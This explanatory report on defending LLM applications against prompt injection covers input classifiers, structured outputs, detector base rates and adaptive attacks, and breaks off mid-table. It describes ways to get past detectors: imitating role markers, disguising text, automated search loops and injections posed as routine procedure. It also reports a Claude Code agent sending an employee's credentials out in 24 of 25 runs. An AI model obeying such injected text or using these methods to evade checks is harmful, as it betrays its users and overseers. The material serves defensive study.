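# Security limits of input classifiers and structured outputs in LLM applications

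## Prompt attacks and the two common defences

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given passage by repeatedly computing a likely next piece of text and appending it. Developers build applications on LLMs by sending the model plain-language instructions along with the material the task needs, such as a customer's question, a web page or an email. Anyone who writes part of that material can put their own instructions in it.

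A prompt attack is text that someone writes to make an LLM application behave against the intent of its developer or user. The best-known kind is prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. In August 2026 it ranked prompt injection first among risks to LLM applications for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP conceded that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. It argues that few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but it is hard to check, since the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare.

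Developers commonly defend against prompt attacks with input classifiers and structured outputs. An input classifier is a separate model or rule set that scores text before the main model uses it and blocks text that scores as an attack. A structured output is model output that must follow a schema, which lists the output's fields, their types and their permitted values. The schema is usually written for JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values.

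Consider an accounts assistant that reads supplier emails and proposes payments. For each email it returns four fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
| --- | --- |
| action | pay, hold or ask |
| account | text in the format of a bank account number |
| amount | a number |
| note | text of up to 200 characters |

An attacker emails the accounts department in a supplier's name. They include an invoice for a plausible sum and write, in ordinary business language, that the supplier's bank account has changed and payments should go to the new one. The email contains no odd characters and no mention of AI, and a careless clerk might fall for it too. If the assistant returns "pay" with the new account and the invoiced amount, the attack has succeeded, even though all four fields match the required format.

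### How an application assembles a prompt

The assistant's developer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that describes the task and the company's payment policy. An employee adds a request, such as dealing with the morning's invoices. The application then fetches the emails and joins everything into one input. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the application concatenates the developer's task with the data.

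Chat models add some order to this with a chat template, which marks each part of the input with a role: system for the developer's text, user for the employee's, and tool for material that the application fetched. The markers are special tokens (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents entirely different marker sequences for the same role across model families. Whichever markers are used, everything ends up in one sequence. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that an agent, meaning an LLM application that can take actions, reads tool output into the same token stream that holds its system prompt and role markers.

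Model developers rank the roles in an instruction hierarchy. System text takes priority over user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but no code enforces it.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He wrote that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt", and argued against the comparison with SQL injection, which security professionals find natural. SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an input such as a web form, a careless application pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent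 this by sending the query and the user's values separately, so the database engine can never interpret a value as a command, whatever the value contains.

David C argues that this fix works because a database processes instructions and data differently, so there is a real distinction to enforce. An LLM only predicts the next token, without separating the two. Detecting injection attempts, training models to favour instructions over data, and marking which text is data are all attempts to impose that distinction on the model. He concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

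The trained ranking depends on the model telling roles apart, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found evidence that four open-weight models do this partly by how text reads, not only by its role markers. The researchers placed identical passages inside different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then put tool markers around user messages from 200 real conversations. The probes still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, because it read like user text. Attacks also succeeded more often when the injected command registered more strongly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate was 2% in the group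 of attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured behaviour instead, using harmless conflicts such as two incompatible rules for naming fields. It tested 14 open-weight models, moving the same instructions between positions, roles and labels. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the lines were in separate messages, that fell to between 23 and 63%. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model (an open-weight family) followed the later line in most cases. The two gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the cases where they acted on either line. This sensitivity to order is a concern for the accounts assistant,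 because the payment policy comes first and the supplier's email comes late. However, neither set of figures should be carried over to the largest commercial models, and Laddha and colleagues tested disagreements rather than attacks. The two studies do establish that the role marker is one of several influences on the model, and that an attacker controls some of the others.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

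In direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the text into the application. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also includes cases where a user alters the model's behaviour by accident. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the application and places the text in something it will later read. The NCSC's example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's system will score it. The bank-change email sent to the accounts assistant is also an indirect injection.

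Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP counts it as one in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Chen and colleagues call the two fundamentally different because they involve different parties. A jailbreak involves a trusted model provider and an untrusted user who wants output that the provider forbids. Prompt injection involves three parties: the provider, the application's developer, and an untrusted supplier of data who works against the developer. The text of an injection can therefore be innocuous in itself. An instruction to print the number 10 violates no safety policy, but it does damage if the application is grading CVs. Safety training and filters for harmful content will therefore miss many injections. The term "prompt attack" covers both injections and jailbreaks, but a defence that works well against jailbreaks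 may do little against injections.

### From email to payment

The supplier's email passes through these steps:

1. The application fetches the email from the mailbox.
2. The input classifier scores the email's text. If the score passes a threshold, the application sets the email aside and the main model never reads it.
3. The application joins the system prompt, the employee's request and the email into one prompt.
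4. The model generates its output token by token. The schema acts here if the application uses constrained decoding, which excludes every token that would break the format. Otherwise the application checks the format after generation.
5. The application parses the output. If the output names a function and its arguments (here, a payment function with an account and an amount), it is a tool call.
6. The application runs the function, using its own credentials, and the payment enters the queue.

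The model writes a payment proposal as text at step 4, and ordinary software makes the payment at step 6. Unless the developer adds a check between parsing and execution, the software will execute any well-formed proposal.

The attacker's position looks weak. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the attacker controls only the content of one tool result, and not the system prompt, the user's task, the tool declarations or the serving configuration. A stranger who emails the accounts department has about the same amount of control.

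### Four questions about one payment

Before the payment goes out, the company has reason to put four separate questions:

| Question | Control that addresses it | Likely result for the bank-change email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the input look like an attack? | Input classifier | Passes: it reads like routine supplier mail |
| Is the output well formed? | Schema | Passes: four valid fields |
| Is the output correct? | Semantic check, such as a comparison with the company's supplier records | Fails, if the company makes the comparison |
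| Is the action permitted? | Authorization rule | Depends on the rule; fails if a new account needs a second approver |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A classifier may flag an honest supplier's email that says "please disregard my previous email, the correct invoice is attached." A genuine invoice, read correctly, may exceed the amount the assistant is allowed to pay without a manager's approval. A payment well within that limit may still go to the wrong account.

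Neither the input classifier nor the schema checks correctness or permission, and the bank-change email exploits both gaps. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. This attacker does not even need to rephrase, because the email contains no telltale phrase. The email's claim is false, but someone can discover that only by checking a record that the attacker did not write.

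Computer security has an older name for this permission problem, the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing legitimate authority that they themselves lack. For example, an attacker who cannot log in to a payment system can email instructions to an assistant that can. David C proposes that developers treat prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with an LLM they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion. If a system calls tools based on model output, the worst case is the same as giving the attacker those tools directly.

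He passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the accounts assistant from paying anyone, since suppliers have no right to draw on the company's account. That seems too strict for a useful product, but the rule does identify the problem, which is the authority the assistant keeps while it reads a stranger's text. OWASP's 2026 advice, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, is similar. It is to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to constrain what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

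### Structured outputs are not structured queries

Structured outputs, which constrain what the model produces, are easily confused with structured queries, which separate the developer's instruction from the data in the model's input. Chen and colleagues proposed structured queries as the nearest equivalent they could build to parameterised SQL queries. A front end puts reserved tokens between the instruction and the data, and deletes any text in the data that imitates those tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a mix of clean examples and examples whose data contained an extra instruction that the desired response ignored.

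On two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, this cut the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to 2% or less. Attacks that a program optimises for each case succeeded more often. One, which uses a second LLM to write the injections, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 36% on Mistral, down from 100%. Another, which uses the model's own gradients, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, though an outside attacker often cannot obtain those gradients. Both models are small and from an earlier generation, so the figures are out of date. They still support the NCSC's point about the SQL comparison, because a parameterised query does not fail half the time when the attacker tries harder.

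More recent work finds gaps in the separation at a lower level. Zhan and colleagues studied injected text that imitates a model's role markers. The server can encode these imitations as the real reserved tokens or as ordinary characters. Using ordinary characters lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families, but by only 8 on Qwen3-8B. A standard software option controls this encoding, but only for tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a repository of open models. In 33 of them, the option does not cover the markers around tool output, where a supplier's email would arrive.

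Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the attack in the bank-change email. The new account number is data, and the assistant's job is to extract account numbers, so a model that ignored every instruction in the email could still copy the number into the account field. The number would then pass schema validation because it has the correct format.

### What the success figures count

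Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. Studies define that goal differently, so their figures often can't be compared. Zhan and colleagues describe two widely used test suites. In InjecAgent, an attack succeeds when the agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned result. AgentDojo runs whole tasks over several turns and checks whether the agent achieved the injected goal. Chen and colleagues mostly counted replies in which the model printed a specified word. For the accounts assistant, one could count emails that lead to a proposed payment or emails that lead to money leaving the bank. These two rates would be very different at a company with a careful approver.

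The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a classifier blocks. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the application completes when no attack is present. An attack success rate means little without these two measures, because an assistant that rejects every email has an attack success rate of zero but cannot do its job of paying suppliers. Measures of utility also vary. Chen and colleagues reported how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their model's answers to those of a reference model, which gives some indication of general writing quality but does not measure whether invoices get paid.

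## How input classifiers work and what they cost

Developers usually build an input classifier by training a small language model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026) built several this way in *PIDS-Bench* to test how such classifiers fail.

### From labelled text to a decision

Shire and Kim assembled 35,000 prompts, a little over half of them attacks. The attacks came mostly from public collections of prompt injections. The harmless prompts came mostly from public collections of requests to chatbots, which an LLM then reworded. Shire and Kim used 27,093 prompts to train, 3,989 to choose a threshold and 3,918 for the final test. They kept all paraphrases of an example in the same portion, so the test contained no near-copies of the training data.

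Their strongest detector started from DeBERTa, a pretrained model that analyzes text rather than generating it. The model scores each training example between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights to push the scores for attacks towards 1 and those for harmless text towards 0. The detector reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so an application would have to split a long email thread into pieces or leave part of it unread.

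Shire and Kim set the threshold by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and keeping the one with the highest F1 on the second portion of the data. F1 combines recall (the share of attacks the detector catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are real attacks).

When a text scores above the threshold, the application can block the whole input, remove the suspect part and pass on the rest, or continue processing and flag the input for a person to review. If the detector is wrong, blocking does the most harm. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes rephrase after a model refuses a request, but the main model never receives a blocked input. For example, an invoice blocked by mistake stays unpaid until somebody looks for it.

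### Rules, small classifiers and LLM judges

The oldest approach uses no training. A developer writes patterns for phrases common in attacks, and the application treats any match as an attack. Shire and Kim wrote a deliberately basic rule set as a lower bound, and it caught 3.5% of the attacks in their test.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tests a much fuller set of rules from prompt-shield, an open-source tool. On three public benchmarks totaling 8,276 attacks, the rules caught 64%, 55% and 85% of attacks. They caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler indirect injections without such wording. On a further dataset, the same rules reached an F1 of 0.033, which means they missed almost every attack. Munirathinam is testing their own tool, which gives them no reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

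Small fine-tuned classifiers can recognise some paraphrases that rules miss. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. The LLM Guard toolkit's injection scanner uses Protect AI's detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. A common failure of such models is blocking harmless text that contains words typical of attacks, and PIGuard was designed to reduce it.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that a developer asks whether an input is an attack. Munirathinam cites SelfDefend, which runs a second LLM solely to classify what goes into the first. A developer can change a judge's criteria by editing its instructions, without collecting new training data. A judge requires another LLM call for every document, and it also has to read the attacker's text.

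PIDS-Bench includes no judge of this kind. The nearest is Llama Guard 3-1B, a small LLM trained to recognise unsafe content in general, which says little about how a large model would do if asked specifically about injection. Shire and Kim ran it and two of the ready-made classifiers at their default settings:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts blocked |
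| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI's detector | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% |

These figures show what a developer gets without tuning, and Shire and Kim warn against using them to rank the models. Prompt Guard 2's detection rate may be low partly because the attacks Meta trained it on differ from those in the benchmark. The comparison did not include PIGuard.

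### Screening tool responses inside an agent

In an agent, the text that most needs screening arrives through tools. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on tool responses as a baseline for its own defence, which trains the main model to resist injections. The classifier scored each new tool response separately. If the safety score fell below 0.5, the application replaced the entire response with a short notice that it had omitted the data because of a detected injection, and the agent continued.

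On AgentDojo's multi-step tasks, the results without and with the classifier were:

| Main model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% | 48.5% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% → 2.7% | 80.0% → 58.6% | 88.7% → 88.7% |

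The classifier cut successful attacks by more than half on every model, with almost no effect on ordinary work. During attacks, however, the agent lost information it needed, because that information was in the discarded response. If someone slips an injection into a genuine invoice thread, the accounts assistant loses the invoice along with the injection.

For Qwen, which already resisted most attacks, the classifier prevented about 3 successful attacks per 100 attempts but also stopped 21 tasks from being completed. Those losses occur only among attacked tasks, so a company could reasonably accept them if attacks are rare and a successful one is expensive.

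The benefit was smaller on AgentDyn, a suite of longer tasks in which outside content may also contain instructions the agent should follow. The classifier reduced attack success there from 53.4% to 37.9% on Gemma and from 4.2% to 3.3% on Qwen.

Each attack in the InjecAgent suite has a base version, which contains only the attacker's instruction, and an enhanced version, which adds a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its other instructions. With Nemotron, Prompt Guard 2 cut the success rate of the enhanced attacks from 33.7% to 0.2%, but that of the base attacks only from 26.7% to 24.7%. It seems to have been detecting the stock phrase, which an attacker can leave out.

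All of these attacks were static, meaning nobody adjusted them to get past the classifier. Attackers who do adjust them can be expected to succeed more often.

### The threshold and the base rate

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Shire and Kim moved the threshold of Protect AI's detector from its default of 0.5 to 0.002, the value that gave the best F1 on their validation data. Detection rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, and the share of harmless security-related prompts it blocked rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

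Whether a given false positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an application reads 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are attacks, and its classifier detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate:

- Of the 100 attacks, it flags 90.
- Of the 999,900 harmless documents, it flags 9,999.
- Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, which is 0.9%.

In general, if *a* is the share of documents that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*). When *a* is tiny, this share depends mainly on the false positive rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in this example would add only 10 real alarms. For half the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless documents.

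Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their DeBERTa detector, which had an F1 of 0.988 on a test set where about half the prompts were attacks. If one in 10 inputs were an attack, 89% of its alarms would be real. That would drop to 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

A classifier can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. If a clerk needs two minutes to check an alarm, the 10,089 alarms take about 336 hours, or a little under four hours for each attack found. That is worth the time if each attack would have diverted a large payment. But a clerk who sees 111 false alarms for every real one may stop checking properly. Blocking flagged documents without review is harder to justify, since the company would lose 9,999 harmless documents to stop 90 attacks.

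A second check on the flagged documents helps because attacks are much more common among them. If another detector with the same error rates made independent mistakes, 81 attacks and about 100 harmless documents would remain, and 45% of the final alarms would be real. That assumption is optimistic, because two detectors trained on similar data will probably wrongly flag the same harmless emails.

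The 90% detection rate in the example may be generous too. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how many attacks detectors catch when the false positive rate is held at 1%, 5% or 10%. They trained on 694 prompts drawn from three public collections of jailbreaks and injections, and averaged the results over three different splits of the data. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model, similar in kind to DeBERTa, gave these results:

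| Test data | Caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same collections as the training data | 55% | 96% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 44% | 58% | 63% |

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector did far better on familiar data, catching 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. They had about 39 times as much training data, which probably explains much of the gap. Akinrele and Gowda also took these operating points from the test results. A company has to choose its threshold before it knows what false positive rate it will produce on next month's mail.

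### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Harmless text that shares vocabulary with attacks causes much of the trouble. To measure this, Li and colleagues built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in injections. Akinrele and Gowda mixed these prompts with 339 real attacks from another collection. At a 1% false positive rate, Protect AI's detector caught none of the attacks, and at 5% it caught about one, because it scored a good number of the harmless prompts higher than nearly every real attack. A much simpler model based on word frequencies caught 23% and 54% of the attacks at the same two rates.

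On a larger injection benchmark without these lookalikes, Protect AI's detector compared well with the models Akinrele and Gowda trained. A developer who tested it only on that benchmark would have had little warning of its problems with the lookalikes.

A model generated the prompts in NotInject around chosen trigger words, so they may not resemble what people really write. Shire and Kim therefore collected 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions or AI behaviour from public chat and instruction datasets, and wrote another 600 that were meant to be difficult. Two annotators independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

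Their DeBERTa detector blocked 1.2% of ordinary harmless text in the main test. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocked 31% of the collected prompts and 48% of the written ones. Protect AI's detector blocked 8% of the collected prompts and 41% of the written ones.

Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for three kinds of detector, training each five times from different random starting points. None reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking 10% or less of the collected prompts. At that F1, DeBERTa blocked 23% of them on average at best. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of all the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher. Avoiding those false alarms would require a threshold so high that many attacks would get through.

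Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained the classifier. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected prompts. The added prompts resembled the written ones, and Shire and Kim did not test whether adding examples more like the collected prompts would work. A practical test for the accounts department would be to run the classifier on its own old mail.

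These rates also don't predict how often false alarms will occur in ordinary use, because Shire and Kim chose their prompts to provoke them, and suppliers rarely write about AI security. When Dhouib and colleagues added Prompt Guard 2 in tests on five sets of ordinary tool-using tasks, Gemma's and Qwen's scores stayed the same and Nemotron's changed by at most 1.5 points.

### Disguised and unfamiliar text

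Attackers can disguise words by swapping letters for digits, using lookalike characters from other alphabets or inserting invisible characters. Shire and Kim tested their trained detectors on 405 attacks disguised in these ways, and the detectors caught between 97% and 99%. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the test shows that a detector can learn known tricks but doesn't measure how it would handle a new one.

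Unfamiliar subject matter caused both missed attacks and blocked harmless text. Shire and Kim built 500 test prompts for each of four fields, half harmless and half attacks. A detector based on DistilBERT, a smaller model than DeBERTa, caught only 44% of the attacks written in the vocabulary of computer code. In the legal material it caught 99% of attacks but also blocked 25% of harmless texts, though the 25% figure varied a lot between training runs. In finance it caught every attack and blocked 1% of harmless texts. The finance result is encouraging for the accounts assistant, but the harmless texts were questions and answers about finance, which read differently from supplier emails.

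The false alarm rate also depends on the input's format. Tool responses often arrive as JSON, so Shire and Kim wrapped some of their difficult harmless prompts in it. The DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of the wrapped prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of difficult prompts in their original form. Burying a prompt in surrounding text raised the rate to 80%. A developer who tests a classifier on plain messages may therefore see many more false alarms than expected when using it on tool output.

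### The case for using one anyway

A classifier is still one of the easiest defences to add. It works with a commercial model that the developer cannot retrain, and the developer can replace the classifier without changing the rest of the application. Running it on every tool response should add little to the bill, since the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Gemma-4-12B, the smallest agent model in Dhouib and colleagues' comparison.

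An input classifier also stops attacks that people reuse. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector caught at least 96% of the attacks of each type in their data, including role-play, requests for protected information and encoded instructions, while blocking 1.3% of the harmless prompts in the same test. Many attackers will copy a known attack before they try to invent one, so known attacks are worth blocking.

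The scores are useful even when the application blocks nothing. Operators can see when one sender's messages keep scoring just under the threshold, which may mean the sender is probing it. Munirathinam's tool acts on this pattern. In one test, it blocked an input that would otherwise have passed because the same source had already sent ten suspicious inputs, each too weak to block alone. Akinrele and Gowda discuss using scores to decide clear cases automatically and send uncertain ones to a person or a more expensive model.

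### The bank-change email

None of this helps much with the bank-change email, which contains no command or telltale phrase for a rule to match. A trained classifier might flag its wording, but genuine suppliers announce bank changes in much the same words.

Better training cannot fully fix this, because the detectors in PIDS-Bench see only one piece of text at a time. Suppose a real supplier and an impostor send notices that are identical except for the account number, and both numbers look equally plausible. The text gives the classifier no way to tell the notices apart, so it will generally block both or pass both. Across many such pairs, it will block about the same share of real notices as false ones.

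The classifier could easily rate the honest supplier's email as more likely to be an attack than the fraudulent one, because the supplier asks the department to "disregard" an earlier email. "Disregard" was one of the words that counted most heavily towards an attack in Shire and Kim's word-frequency model.

An LLM judge could be more useful if the developer had it flag every email that mentions new bank details instead of looking for attacks. The application could then hold any related payments until a clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. The judge would sort mail by topic, and the phone call would establish whether the new account is genuine.

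## What happens when attackers adapt to the classifier

Shire and Kim, like Dhouib and colleagues, tested classifiers on attacks written before the test began. A real attacker can watch an attempt fail, change the text and try again. An adaptive attack is one developed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works or feedback from it.

A detection rate on a fixed set of attacks is an average over that set. If a classifier catches 95 out of 100, the attacker needs only one text like the five it missed. This kind of classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a text that gets through once will keep getting through until somebody changes the classifier or its threshold. The attacker's main work is finding the first such text, and a detection rate on a fixed set doesn't measure how hard that is.

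*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems with testing defences on public attack collections. These collections are small and consist of prompts that worked on earlier models, and developers often build their defences around similar examples, so a good score may only show that a defence stops familiar attacks. Real attackers also write prompts that are in no collection. In the researchers' experience, defences that report near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

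In their tests of GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, AgentDojo's stock attack never succeeded, but an automated search that learned from its failed attempts succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences in October 2025. All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, keeps the promising ones and uses them to propose better candidates. They ran this loop in four ways:

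- Gradient attacks use the target model's internals to estimate which word fragments to swap. The researchers found these unreliable and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking LLM. It writes a text, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts the attacker's weights towards whatever scored well.
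- Search uses an LLM without retraining it. Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second LLM rated the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
- Human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. For defences that protect an agent, the figures below are for the search attack with Gemini-2.5 Pro as the main model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

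| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a system prompt optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
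| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector | Classifies text | 90% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies text | 94% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text (Google's proprietary service) | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Got past it in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 89% |

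The rows aren't a ranking of the defences, because the tests used different tasks and definitions of success. For StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a chosen word. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly did this by imitating system-level text.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Their attack would certainly have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios.

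### What the detectors changed

The most useful comparison for a developer is between the same agent with and without a detector. During the search, the attacker received the detector's confidence score and its verdict on each attempt. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, the results were:

| Detector | Stock attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
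| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every stock attack, but 71% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. It still did better than the other three detectors, though the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and gave much less protection. The median effort covers only scenarios where the search for a working attack succeeded, so it understates the effort needed in the harder ones.

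The researchers write that all the filters substantially harm the agent's usefulness, but their figures don't support that for Prompt Guard 2. With that filter, usefulness fell by two percentage points on Gemini and rose slightly on GPT-5 Mini. This fits what Dhouib and colleagues found on ordinary tasks. Prompt Guard 2 also did the least to stop the adaptive attack, which succeeded in 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with or without it.

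These results are for an attacker with generous resources. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to break. They ran the agent tests on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's messaging, travel and office suites, and skipped its banking suite because they considered it less realistic. None of the scenarios closely resembles the accounts assistant's work.

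An attacker who emails an accounts department won't see the classifier's score, but they can download Protect AI's detector or Prompt Guard 2 and test attacks on a copy. They would have to guess which detector the company uses, and the text would still have to work on a main model whose instructions they can't read. If the assistant's "ask" output leads to a reply to the sender, that reply also gives the attacker some feedback.

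### The human contest

The human attackers had less help than the search. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the contest software reported whether each attempt had worked. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they still beat every challenge.

People and the search attempted 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since a scenario counted as beaten if any participant succeeded, and the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

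The contest also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each detector. On one messaging task, adding Prompt Guard 2 coincided with a rise from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini-2.5 Flash and from 1.5% to 8.9% on Grok 4, and with almost no change on GPT-5 Mini (1.4% to 1.3%). The detector probably didn't help the attackers, who may have tried harder on the defended version or reused what they had learned on the undefended one. Still, these results provide no evidence that the detector hindered them.

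Most submissions failed, even in challenges that somebody eventually beat. An attacker can have a low success rate per attempt and still nearly always succeed eventually.

### Attacks that look harmless

Nasr and colleagues say the detectors fail because many successful texts are not obviously harmful and contain no clear attempt to override the user. They typically look like workplace procedure, such as a log entry that company policy requires or a notification that has to go out before the task can continue. A detector that sees only the text can't flag it without also flagging a lot of genuine office mail. Shire and Kim's difficult harmless prompts show the same problem, since they are hard to distinguish from attacks.

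The automated search also tried encodings, misspellings, other languages and unusual file formats. A filter that is weaker than the model it protects can miss content that the model understands.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar weakness, found in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving a ready-made prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the legitimate user, Anthropic says there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch". This was direct injection, while injection through a supplier's email is indirect. Both rely on a request that would be ordinary if the person behind it were honest.

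Anthropic prefers to scan tool results before they reach the model, because once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized call.

Nasr and colleagues describe detectors as easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They consider detectors a limited part of a wider defence, but don't recommend abandoning them.

### Reading the model instead of the text

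One response is to look for the attack inside the main model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads these activations. The theory is that an attacker can disguise wording more easily than its effect on the model.

To find the right layer, they gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers, the role of a company's customer service agent, then sent it attacks that told it to abandon the role. When the model complied, they repeated the run but replaced the activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. This seldom changed the outcome in the first half of the network, but at layer 24 it turned about 90% of the compliant runs into resistant ones.

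The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the activations at layer 24 and tested it against 100 harmless queries that used vocabulary typical of attacks. Their main measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The activation classifier reached 0.993, and Protect AI's text classifier reached 0.709. The activation classifier also caught every attack that replaced letters with digits, while a version using layer 1 caught 13.3% of them.

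Next came an adaptive attack. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and used gradients to find a suffix that lowered the detector's score while the model still complied. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of attacks caught was:

| Detector | Plain attacks | With the suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at layer 24 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
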